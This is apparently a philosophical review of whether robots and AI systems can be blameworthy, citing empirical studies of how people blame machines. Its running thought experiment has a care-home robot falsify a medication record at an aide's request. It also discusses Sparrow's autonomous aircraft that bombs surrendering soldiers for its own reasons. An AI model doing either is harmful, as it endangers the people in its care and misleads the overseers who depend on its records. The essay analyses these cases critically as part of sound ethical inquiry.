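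One can defend the possibility of machine moral agency without claiming that any machine has it. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler examines large language models and reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards. She concludes that they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only minimal moral competence. She finished the thesis in January 2025, so her conclusions are about systems that developers have since replaced.

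### Control

Véliz says that people feel no moral outrage at algorithms partly because algorithms "could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input". Taken strictly, this reason would also apply to the aide if the world is deterministic, because she could not have acted otherwise given her constitution and circumstances. Véliz deliberately leaves free will aside, so her argument has to rest on a more ordinary kind of control.

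She means control over one's goals. A self-driving car cannot decide to see the countryside instead of taking its owner to work, and no chess program switches itself off in protest at playing chess. Hakli and Mäkelä make a similar point with the story of a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. The story is plausible about a man, but they ask whether we can even imagine it about a robot. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can perceive, learn and act without an operator, which doesn't imply that it can choose its goals.

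Semler requires less than this. On her account, a moral agent must be able to weigh reasons and let them guide its decisions, so that it would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. The care-home robot has this control if evidence about whether the round took place would change what it enters. It could have such control without having chosen its ultimate goals, and few people choose theirs from scratch.

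Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. This is less convincing for language models, because users often change a model's answer by offering a reason. But rewording the question can also change the answer, as happened in the simulated workplaces described earlier. A robot that made the false entry because of a particular wording would have had little control over it, whatever explanation it gave afterwards.

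### A character that others designed

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even if engineers built robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values, those robots might not be responsible for what they do, because it matters how an agent acquired its capacities. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who describes pairs of people with identical minds. One acquired her values authentically, and the other has hers because somebody manipulated her. Mele holds that only the first is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that every robot is like the manipulated person, since engineers gave it its character.

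Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that whether manipulation rules out responsibility depends on the sense of responsibility. In the free-will debate, where arguments about manipulation come from, the claim is usually that a manipulated person does not deserve harmful blame. That may be true of robots too, but it doesn't protect them from a negative judgement of their character. A man who is ruthless because of a bad childhood, or because neuroscientists tampered with his brain, is still ruthless, even if it may be unfair to punish him.

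This seems right about what Watson called attributability, but it does not weaken the argument against accountability. Hakli and Mäkelä face a further difficulty, though. In their 2019 paper, as quoted by Altehenger and colleagues, they also object that robots "are not able to shed their preprogrammed attitudes". Yet they are willing to suppose that a robot can reflect critically on its values and revise them, and such a robot could presumably shed some. Their only remaining objection would then be that somebody else originally installed the values, which was also true of the soldier's son. A designer's influence may be so much more deliberate and complete than a parent's that it makes a difference, but this would need an argument.

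### Doing wrong without deserving blame

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose 2004 paper Véliz discusses, hold that a machine can be a moral agent without being blameworthy. They call an agent morally accountable for a good or evil if it is the source, which is a much weaker sense of "accountable" than Watson's. To be morally responsible, the agent also needs the right intentional states. On this view, which they describe as "mind-less morality", the care-home robot could be the moral agent behind the false entry even if it has no mind.

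Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise and blame. She also points out that a tornado operates without human help, yet nobody considers it an agent, let alone a moral one. If being the source of a harm were enough for moral blame, moral blame would differ very little from the causal blame that people direct at hurricanes.

Semler's thesis offers a stricter version of the same idea. She distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose acts can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be responsible for those acts. By this distinction, a robot could do something wrong without deserving blame. She thinks existing systems fall well short of both standards.

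### Blame for a lack of good will

Altehenger and colleagues argue that some current or near-future AI systems can deserve blame, but only in the sense of attributability. An act is attributable in this sense when it expresses something morally relevant about whoever did it, as an act meant to hurt someone does and an accident does not. If a person means to hurt someone, it is fitting to judge them cruel and to disapprove of the act. Altehenger and colleagues count this judgement and disapproval as a form of blame, even without anger or resentment. Blame of this kind doesn't imply that the wrongdoer deserves punishment.

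The main example compares a taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber. Travis cares only about profit. He has learned that it usually pays to obey the traffic rules, and that it pays to break them when nobody is watching. One night, in a narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He cannot drive around him, and stopping or turning back would delay him. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody will find out, so he runs the man over. Tesber has the same goal and has learned the same lessons. It detects a man in the same position, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so.

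Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations and acts accordingly. If Tesber is not blameworthy, something has to explain the difference, and the obvious suggestion is that a machine is "indifferent" only in a metaphorical sense. To show that it can be literally indifferent, Altehenger and colleagues adopt a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire*, which explains caring in terms of intrinsic desire, or wanting something for its own sake. In outline, the argument is:

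1. An agent is blameworthy for behaviour that results from an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or from the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good.
2. AI systems such as Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, nor any other relevant desire for the right or the good.
4. This lack explains why it ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy.

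The claim that a machine can have desires looks like the hardest to defend. Altehenger and colleagues test it against four theories of what a desire is:

- On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit, and no deeper goal lies behind this. Someone might object that its representations are not real beliefs because they play no part in speech, but that test would also deny desires to infants and most animals.
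- Teleofunctionalists identify a desire with a state whose function is to cause such behaviour. The function can come from evolution, from learning or from a designer's intentions.
- According to the reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder hold, someone intrinsically desires a thing if representing it makes a positive signal in her learning system more likely. Louis is learning to dance with Ella. When he steps correctly she smiles, and because his learning system treats her smile as a reward, he becomes more likely to repeat the step. On this theory, that makes him someone who wants people to smile at him for its own sake. Reinforcement learning gives machines a mechanism of the same kind.
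- On the phenomenological theory, a desire is a disposition to have certain feelings, such as pleasure when one believes that the thing has happened. This is the least favourable theory for machines. Altehenger and colleagues say only that nobody yet knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we cannot rule machines out.

The claim that Tesber killed because it lacked a desire also requires an account of when an absence counts as a cause. Crops fail because the rains did not come, not because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, although that would also have saved the crops. Arpaly and Schroeder explain that an absence counts as a cause only if the missing thing is present and makes a difference in nearby possible worlds, ones not too different from ours. Tesber passes this test, since its designers could easily have given it a desire not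 to kill, or it could have learned one, and it would then have stopped. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so the theory does not imply that they are blameworthy.

Robots could also show good will. Altehenger and colleagues mention a healthcare robot that wants to relieve suffering for its own sake and acts on that desire. The care-home robot, by contrast, might want only to complete the tasks the staff set. In that case, if it would have refused to make the false entry had it also wanted the residents to be safe, the entry expresses a lack of good will and the robot is blameworthy for it.

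### How a critic would attack it

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, particularly the idea that to care about something is just to desire it intrinsically. Altehenger and colleagues say that they presuppose this principle and cannot fully defend it. David Shoemaker instead identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions, and Scanlon and Angela Smith base an agent's quality of will on normative judgements. Altehenger and colleagues set these rival accounts aside because they don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make normative judgements. A critic who accepts one of these accounts can agree that Tesber wants profit and still deny that it is indifferent to the man in the road in the way that Travis is.

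The taxi case makes this denial tempting. We naturally assume that Travis knows what it is to kill someone, knows that it is wrong, and doesn't care. The description of Tesber doesn't imply that it knows any of this. It may represent the man only as an obstacle and a source of delay, which would make it morally blind rather than ruthless. Arpaly herself states the principle behind this objection in an earlier book that Véliz quotes. She writes that we cannot praise or blame a creature that cannot be expected to perceive morally relevant features, "any more than an elephant can be expected to perceive legal factors".

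Altehenger and colleagues could reply that many theorists hold psychopaths blameworthy in the attributability sense despite a similar blindness. They could also revise the example so that Tesber represents the man as a person who would die, and this makes no difference to its choice. Tesber would then be much more like Travis. But the argument would then depend on moral understanding after all, at least enough for the machine to count as indifferent rather than ignorant, and a simple profit-maximiser would not qualify for blame.

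The condition about nearby possible worlds faces another objection. Tesber could easily have had a desire not to kill because its programmers could easily have installed one, but that possibility was open to them rather than to Tesber. An otherwise identical taxi built on hardware that nobody could reprogram and that could not learn might not meet the condition. It would then escape blame for the same act done with the same desires, which is hard to believe.

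A critic could also say that the conclusion is too weak to matter. Blame without anger, sanctions or a demand for an answer is close to the unemotional grading that Watson complained about. Altehenger and colleagues think such blame still differs from calling a machine defective, because it evaluates what the machine wants and how it acts on that. They rely on the conclusion being this limited when they answer people who find blameworthy machines absurd. The same limit means that the resident's family could not cite their argument to justify resentment.

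Véliz worries that if we treat machines as moral agents, the people who design and deploy them will escape responsibility, as does Wasserziehr in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*. But this concern doesn't refute Altehenger and colleagues, who allow that Tesber's designers or users may be blameworthy as well. And even if believing that robots deserve blame had bad effects, those effects wouldn't be evidence that the belief is false.

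### Whether resentment is ever fitting

Resenting a robot means treating it as a participant in moral life. The alternative is what Strawson called the objective attitude. He described two kinds of reasons not to resent someone. Sometimes the circumstances excuse the act, as when someone steps on my foot because she was pushed. In other cases, the agent is exempt because of what it is, as a small child is. A robot that misheard a room number might have an excuse. Philosophers who recommend the objective attitude toward today's AI make the broader claim that all such systems are exempt.

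Those who deny that a machine can deserve blame can argue this separately for each sense of responsibility. A robot's values come from the people who designed and deployed it, so its acts reveal no character of its own. It can report the process that led to the false entry, but it made no judgement that it could justify. It also cannot weigh the resident's interests or see the matter from her side, so it is pointless to demand angrily that it recognise what it did to her.

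The point about character is the argument from design again, and the same reply applies, that values can belong to an agent wherever they came from. The point about accountability is harder to answer because it rests on Watson's view that a moral demand makes sense only if its target can understand it. But a robot with the understanding Semler describes would no longer be so clearly exempt from such demands.

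Daniel Tigard takes a middle position. Altehenger and colleagues cite him as holding that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense, and that talk of a machine's not caring is merely metaphorical. His notion of technological answerability requires a system to recognise that a person wants an answer and to respond suitably. If the night nurse asks why the ten o'clock dose is in the record, and the robot replies that an aide asked for the entry and that no sensor confirmed the round, it has answered her in this sense. The reply gives the nurse what she needs to protect the resident, but not yet a justification. Tigard's proposal seems more persuasive as a requirement on how to build robots than as an account of when they deserve blame.

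People who accept the objective attitude may say that when they feel angry with a robot, they are really angry with its makers. *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, calls it unclear that such emotions respond only to the human designers, and even less clear that emotions directed at the machines themselves are irrational.

In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love even if they lack consciousness, and concludes that they could also be appropriate objects of moral concern. If he is right, a system's lack of consciousness does not by itself require us to take the objective attitude toward it. But this is much easier to argue for love than for resentment. Parents love newborn babies, who understand no demands and have done nothing to deserve love, whereas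 resentment implies that its target ignored a demand it could have met.

### Two robots that behave alike

Imagine two care homes with robots that look the same. One robot follows a fixed rule to enter any dose that a staff member confirms. The other weighs the residents' safety, the accuracy of the record and its duty to cooperate with staff before it decides. For a year they have made the same entries. Tonight an aide in each home asks for a false entry, and both robots make it.

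Véliz would find neither robot blameworthy because neither feels anything, and Hakli and Mäkelä would agree because engineers designed both. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory treats the two robots differently, because it applies only when an agent's desires, or the lack of them, explain the behaviour as an attempt to get what the agent wants. The rule-following robot isn't trying to get anything, so its entry expresses no will, good or bad, and any blame belongs to whoever chose the rule.

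Whether the robot that weighs reasons deserves blame depends on how it weighed them. If it gave the residents' safety almost no weight, the entry shows a lack of good will. If it gave their safety great weight but wrongly calculated that nobody would come to harm, it made a mistake and may deserve no blame. So only the robot that took the residents into account can be blameworthy for failing them. Similarly, we blame adults for carelessness that we would overlook in a toddler.

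So far, an investigator could tell the robots apart by trying other requests. If an aide confirmed a lethal dose, the rule-following robot would enter it and the other might not. But suppose engineers extend the rulebook to cover every possible request, with the same response and explanation that the other robot would give after weighing reasons. The tests that Semler takes from Hills would then no longer distinguish the two robots.

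Theories of desire that agreed about Tesber disagree in this case. If a desire is just a disposition to act, the two robots have the same desires and are equally blameworthy. On the reward theory, a robot needs the right kind of learning system to have desires, so a robot that only follows a rulebook has none. Malle and Scheutz expect a robot's conduct to matter more to people than its internal structure, so they would presumably predict that people will treat the two alike.

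In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho rejects the general idea that robots are morally equivalent to human agents if they behave as well as humans do. Semler's thesis also gives some importance to what happens inside the agent. She argues that handing a moral decision to an existing AI system replaces a moral action with mere behaviour, even if the system's output is reliable. Neither explains how to recognise the difference in a particular robot. The night nurse has only the record and the robot's answers to her questions. If only one of these robots deserves blame, she could not find out which by talking to them.

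## What people do when they blame robots, and whether they should

The night nurse can get angry with the robot without working out what goes on inside it. Psychologists have tested whether people blame machines, how much, and whether they then blame anyone else less. The results bear on whether people should blame robots, since a common objection is that doing so lets the people behind the robot escape blame.

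### Blame in experiments

Most of the experiments use written stories, but Kahn and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, let a robot cause a small, real loss. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, ending with a scavenger-hunt game for a $20 prize. Robovie misjudged how well the student had done and withheld the prize. In 50-minute interviews, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than they would a vending machine. The 65% includes everyone who assigned any accountability, so it doesn't measure how much a typical student blamed the robot.

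Malle and Scheutz have studied a dilemma set in a coal mine. A repairman, or a repair robot, sees four miners on a train that has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill another miner who is working there. In 2015, they and their colleagues reported that people blamed the human more for switching the train and the robot more for leaving it alone. To find out what sort of robot people had been imagining, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), added drawings of a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI system and a human. The first experiment had 633 participants and the third had 423. People rated blame on a slider that ran from none at all to the most blame possible, and these were some of the average ratings when the wording of the story was neutral:

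| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with drawings | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, with drawings | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with drawings | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with drawings | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, and blamed it more for acting than for not acting. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people see a mechanical-looking robot as rational and unaffected by guilt, and so find it more acceptable for that robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

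The evidence that a robot's appearance affects blame is weak. In the first experiment, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = .11). In the second, with 941 participants, people blamed every kind of agent more for acting than for not acting. In the third, the contrast between the human and the mechanical robot in the drawings narrowly missed significance (p = .08). Wording also mattered in the first experiment, where the difference between human and robot disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto a side rail.

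The table shows that people consistently blamed the robot less than the human for acting. Some of this gap comes from people who refused to blame a machine at all. In the three experiments, 35.5%, 32.5% and 23% of participants explicitly rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, and many of those in the first experiment expressed this by setting the slider to zero. A low average can therefore come from a mix of people who blame the robot about as much as they would a person and people who think the question makes no sense.

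In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) had a small humanoid robot called Nao tell the mine story as its own. It explained that it had not flipped the switch and that four people had died. For half of the participants, it added that it felt guilty and ashamed. In the first study, 108 Americans watched the robot on video, and in the second, 106 Dutch people did. In the third, 106 people met it in a Dutch laboratory.

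The title is misleading. On a scale from 1 (none) to 7, the Americans averaged 3.13 for blaming the robot and 2.64 for punishing it, and the Dutch online group averaged 2.59 and 2.18. Neither group was very willing to blame or punish the robot, though both were slightly more willing to blame it. The title refers to a different result, that the amount of mind people perceived in the robot helped predict how much they would punish it but not how much they would blame it.

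Lee and colleagues suggest that people punish the robot because it seems unfeeling, but in one analysis of the American data, people who perceived more feeling in the robot wanted to punish it more. In the laboratory, perceived mind predicted neither blame nor punishment, and Lee and colleagues conclude that participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. That doesn't follow, because perceived mind could fail to predict blame even in a group that blamed the robot a great deal.

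Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used a scenario without a dilemma. Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each of the 513 participants read that Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions". The scenario also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether the season was dry or rainy. Many people fell ill in the dry season, but nobody did in the rainy one.

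Jarvis's knowledge made the most difference. People blamed Jarvis much more for knowingly taking the risk, and they judged the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They were also willing to say the robot knew about the pollution. When Stuart and Kneer offered weaker phrases, such as "had information", people did not prefer them for the robot any more than for the human. This fits the hypothesis in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) that people blame AI systems because they think such systems can have guilty states of mind.

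When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than the human or the company. It also received less blame than when nobody fell ill, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when there are victims, people want to find a human who will take responsibility, so they play down the robot's part to keep looking for one. The effect needs replication, since it was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it did not (p = .078).

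In all these stories, people judge one agent at a time. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, described cases in driving, medicine and war where a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that followed it, and this difference was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

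### Why the results differ

Meier and colleagues found that people hold humans and machines to the same standards, whereas Malle and Scheutz found a difference in two of their three experiments. The two results are compatible. In the stories that Meier and colleagues used, it is clear who violated a norm. In Malle and Scheutz's mine dilemma, people disagree about what the norm requires, and they may expect a robot to save the greater number but a human not to kill. They could then be equally strict with both and still blame them for different choices.

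How much people blame a robot also depends on its autonomy. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises a study by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed environmental factors. They blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. Stuart and Kneer told their participants that the robot could make its own decisions, and Meier and colleagues also described autonomous machines. People might blame the care-home robot much less if they thought it was following a script.

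People may judge a human more harshly than a machine when the two share control of a task. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that almost 5,000 people were asked about accidents in which a human driver and an intelligent car both made mistakes, and they put more of the blame on the human. Perhaps they thought the human should have been supervising the car. That explanation would not apply to the study by Meier and colleagues, in which the agents were independent.

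Results also depend on what the experimenter asks and who else can be blamed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 199 Americans in the legal tests for negligence and had them act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping in which a criminal used a cloned voice. Only 36% assigned any fault to the AI system itself. By comparison, about two thirds of the students who met Robovie held it accountable, and a similar share of participants in Malle and Scheutz's first two experiments did not reject artificial agents as targets of blame. A robot with a body may attract more blame than software, but the jurors were also judging legal fault, and they could assign it to the company, the user or the victim instead.

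We can't tell from these studies how much a robot's physical presence matters. Lee and colleagues point out that their laboratory participants had met the experimenters and were less anonymous than people online. The participants may have been reluctant to recommend punishing the experimenters' property. The students who met Robovie also faced a robot in person, but it had just cost them $20, while Nao only told a story about fictional people.

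### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. We don't normally hold people responsible for what they could not control. If a wheel comes off a car that its owner has had checked regularly, for example, she is not to blame for the accident. People who make or use a machine that learns have only limited control over it, because its behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict. It also seems to make little sense to blame the machine itself.

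Robert Sparrow's example, from 2007, is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It makes no targeting error and has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, put the general argument in this form:

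1. Self-learning, autonomous systems cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
2. In some situations, it would also be unjust to hold any programmer, user or owner responsible.
3. So autonomous systems can cause harm for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. John Danaher adds that people want to see someone punished when they suffer harm, so a responsibility gap can produce what he calls a retribution gap. He fears that people will then look for scapegoats. Kneer and Christen distinguish two ways this could happen. People might honestly blame the wrong target, or a manufacturer might exploit their blaming habits to direct blame at the robot.

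The second premise is questionable. Stuart and Kneer cite Alex Leveringhaus, who argues that the user of an AI system is responsible for what it causes if she knowingly ran the risk. In the care home, the managers may have known that the robot tends to do what staff ask, and still let it change the medicine record. The manufacturer may never have tested whether it would accept a false entry. If so, they could have predicted that the robot would eventually make an entry like tonight's, though not this particular one. There is a gap only if everyone involved took reasonable care and the robot still did something nobody could have foreseen. This is possible, but we should not assume it whenever a robot acts unexpectedly.

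### What blaming a robot could achieve

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blame is useful for, setting aside whether machines deserve it. They argue that we have a reason to blame AI systems if doing so would still do enough of the valuable things that blaming people does, though other reasons may outweigh it. They don't count retribution among these valuable things because they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer, and they doubt that blame could hurt a machine anyway.

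Blame can also change behaviour. A robot could pass people's complaints to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it, or it could treat blame as feedback and learn from it directly. Altehenger and Menges think a well-designed robot might respond better to blame than people do, since people often blame someone else in return or repeat the offence even though they know better. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes giving robots "machine guilt", an internal state that makes a robot revise its representations after an error, as guilt does in people.

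The other functions do not require the robot to learn anything. People still discuss the wrongs of slaveholders and Nazis who died long ago, and this helps the living understand what they should never do. They could discuss a robot's conduct for the same reason. Blame is also a form of protest. Pedestrians who condemn a self-driving car for putting speed before their safety are standing up for themselves, whether or not the car can understand them. And blame shows others what the speaker cares about. If the nurse says in front of the resident that the robot should never have made that entry, the resident learns that the nurse is on her side.

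The last function is based on Scanlon's view of blame as a change in a relationship. Altehenger and Menges say that after an activist parachuted into a football stadium for Greenpeace and injured two spectators, donors could reasonably have responded by giving Greenpeace less for a while. Similarly, the care home's staff could stop relying on the robot for the medicine record. This could be blame or only prudence, a question Wallace raised about Scanlon's account.

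Some of this is convincing, but using blame to train a robot could backfire. Stuart and Kneer point out that if people blame a robot less when it causes harm than when it avoids harm by luck, a robot that learns from their blame could come to prefer more dangerous situations. The designer of the feedback would have to correct for this, and might do better to measure the harm itself.

Protest and support for the victim are easier to achieve, but neither requires blaming the robot. The nurse could support the resident just as well by condemning the managers' decision to let the robot change the record. Altehenger and Menges reply that the person at fault may not be there, and the victim may need someone to respond on the spot. This is a good reason for the nurse to speak up at once, but she could still condemn the managers rather than the robot.

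They also say blame is informative because it is often almost automatic and therefore hard to fake. If so, a person who blames a robot only because a philosopher has shown her that it is useful tells other people less about her character. The argument works better as a defence of people who already get angry with robots than as advice to start.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reviews many of the same functions but is much more critical of blame. On this account, the main aims of holding people responsible are to cultivate responsible behaviour, and so reduce harm, and to get people to take responsibility, sometimes even for things they did not fully control. Gogoshin accepts that AI systems create responsibility gaps but denies that these gaps are unique to AI or threaten anything we ought to care about. Gogoshin argues that our blaming practices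 already do harm, and that the moral issues with AI have more to do with how moral decisions are made and the aims of the people behind the systems.

By this standard, the family need the managers to tell them honestly what happened and to stop the robot from entering doses that nobody has confirmed, but they don't need a culprit. A manager who was not at fault could still take responsibility. But Mason, one of the philosophers Gogoshin discusses, thinks that people can take responsibility only for their own actions, so the manager could do so for installing the robot, but not strictly for the false entry.

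Managers may often change things only because somebody is angry with them, as a defender of blame could reply, but that is a reason to be angry with the managers rather than the robot.

### Whether it is irrational or wrong

Babushkina (2020), in *Robots to Blame?*, argues that blaming robots is both irrational and morally wrong in itself. It is irrational because it does not satisfy the rational constraints on blame and on related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. Babushkina wants to preserve moral practices that we can justify rationally, now that social robots are taking over roles that only persons used to occupy.

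Altehenger and Menges could accept the first claim without giving up their argument. If someone offered me a large sum to be afraid of a harmless spider, I would have a reason to want to be afraid, but the spider would be no more dangerous. The benefits of blaming a robot likewise don't make the robot a fitting target. They agree that blaming something is fully appropriate only if it is blameworthy, and they argue only that blaming a machine can be worthwhile even if the machine isn't blameworthy.

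It is easier to call resentment of a robot irrational than a calm judgement that the robot gave too little weight to the residents' safety. In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) asks whether anger at AI systems is any more fitting than anger at a car that has broken down. According to Stedtler and Leventi, Tollon thinks that we can take the objective attitude towards AI systems, and that these systems do not erode our ability to hold anyone responsible.

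The claim that blaming robots is wrong in itself, even when no guilty person escapes as a result, is harder to defend. Blaming an innocent person can be wrong even then, because it is unfair to her. But it's hard to see how anyone could be unfair to a machine that has no interests and that blame cannot hurt. If the nurse shouts at the robot in an empty corridor, a critic has to say whom she has wronged or explain how her outburst can be wrong without wronging anybody.

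Stedtler and Leventi raise a more practical concern that people may carry habits from robots over to humans. Many voice assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women. In one experiment they cite, men interrupted voice assistants more often than women did. If people get used to scolding such machines for their errors, they may come to blame women more readily for failing to be helpful. Stedtler and Leventi cite evidence that how people treat a robot can affect how they later treat other people, but they call for research on whether this happens with blame.

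### Whether designers and owners escape

The most serious objection is that people who blame a robot will blame its designers and owners too little. Kneer and Christen tested this with Sparrow's case. They had 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, either an experienced human or an AI system, bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, and they partly excused the general when the pilot was an AI system.

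The trade-off that Meier and colleagues found also supports the objection. Stuart and Kneer mention earlier research in which people who put more blame on an AI system put less on its owners, users or designers. They hope the inverse outcome effect, in which people blame a robot less when it has actually hurt someone, will limit this in real cases, but the evidence for that effect is too weak to rely on.

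However, most of this evidence is about people who work alongside a machine. The general sent the aircraft but did not design it, and Meier and colleagues studied humans who acted independently of the machine. This doesn't show that a manufacturer would escape blame in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues mention a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines had caused, but expected developers to pay more.

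Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment tests the objection more directly, because the company that deployed the AI system was one of the parties. Mock jurors first divided the fault among the company, the user, the victim and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. If jurors had blamed the AI system only in place of the company, its share should have moved to the company. But in between 27% and 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI system, depending on how one calculates it, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

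The range is too wide to show how common the problem is, but the result complicates the objection, because persuading people that robots cannot be at fault doesn't ensure that they will blame the makers. In the care home, people might put more of the blame on the aide, who deserves some of it, or on the resident for not noticing that she had missed a dose. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to a machine bears too much of the responsibility for its failures.

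The worry about deliberate scapegoating is better founded. If people blame a robot more when they believe it makes its own decisions, a company has a motive to describe its robot that way after an accident. The managers of the home could tell the family that "the robot decided" to enter the dose, without saying who gave it access to the record. None of these experiments tests whether such a statement would shift blame when it comes from a company that obviously benefits from it, but the studies of autonomy suggest that it might.

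Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine can draw attention away from the real culprit. They reply that this diversion may sometimes outweigh the reasons for blaming the machine, that sometimes there is no other culprit, and that responding to the victim immediately may sometimes matter more than the diversion. These points are reasonable, but the trade-off in blame between targets makes the diversion harder to avoid than they suggest. If the nurse blames the robot, she should also say explicitly what the managers did wrong, because her listeners may otherwise assume that the robot's fault reduces the managers' fault.

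The law can give victims some protection however people feel about robots. Under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault receives no compensation, so shifting a little blame from the machine to the victim could leave her with nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could recover her full compensation from any one of them. A similar rule covering the care home would protect the resident if jurors put most of the fault on an aide who could not pay. It would not restore any compensation she lost because jurors put some of the fault on her.

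## How a robot's reply changes what people think is permissible

Suppose the aide says "Enter the medicine round as done" without specifying a floor, and the care-home robot asks, "Do you mean the ground floor or both floors?" The aide, and anyone else who hears the question, could reasonably conclude that the robot will make the entry as soon as it has an answer, even though the question expresses no moral opinion and the robot has not yet falsified anything.

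*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* explains this inference with Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice held that people who are cooperating expect each other to ask only for relevant information, and for no more of it than they need. If the robot would refuse to falsify the record for any floor, it wouldn't need to know which floor the aide means. Listeners assume that it does need to know, so they infer that it is willing to falsify at least one floor's record. A later refusal may not fully correct this impression. If someone tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether he means Alice or Bob and then refuses to punch Alice, its refusal doesn't rule out that it would punch Bob.

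Designers don't intend robots to give this impression. Robots that can ask for clarification typically do so as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before they have worked out what the speaker wants or whether it is allowed. So a robot whose moral reasoning would always stop it from punching anyone may still ask whom to punch.

### The request to destroy a computer

*A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018) tested whether a robot's clarifying questions also affect people's own moral judgements. In an online study, 47 Americans imagined a robot with some basic ethical training standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They also rated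 how permissible the robot would think it was, and how certain they were that it would obey an order to do it. Then they imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. After that, they answered the same questions again.

Participants' average rating of how permissible the act was rose from 2.38 to 3.83, so on average they still leaned towards thinking it impermissible, but less firmly than before. Their ratings also became more spread out (the standard deviation rose from 1.85 to 2.38), which suggests that the exchange affected some people much more than others. Their average estimate of the robot's view rose from 3.13 to 4.62, and their certainty that it would obey rose from 4.15 to 5.17.

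Williams and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 1,069 for the rise in people's own ratings. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Here, the data were about 1,069 times as probable on the hypothesis that ratings rise as on the hypothesis that they stay the same or fall. To find out how much to believe a hypothesis, one multiplies the Bayes factor by the odds one gave it beforehand:

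odds after seeing the data = Bayes factor × odds before

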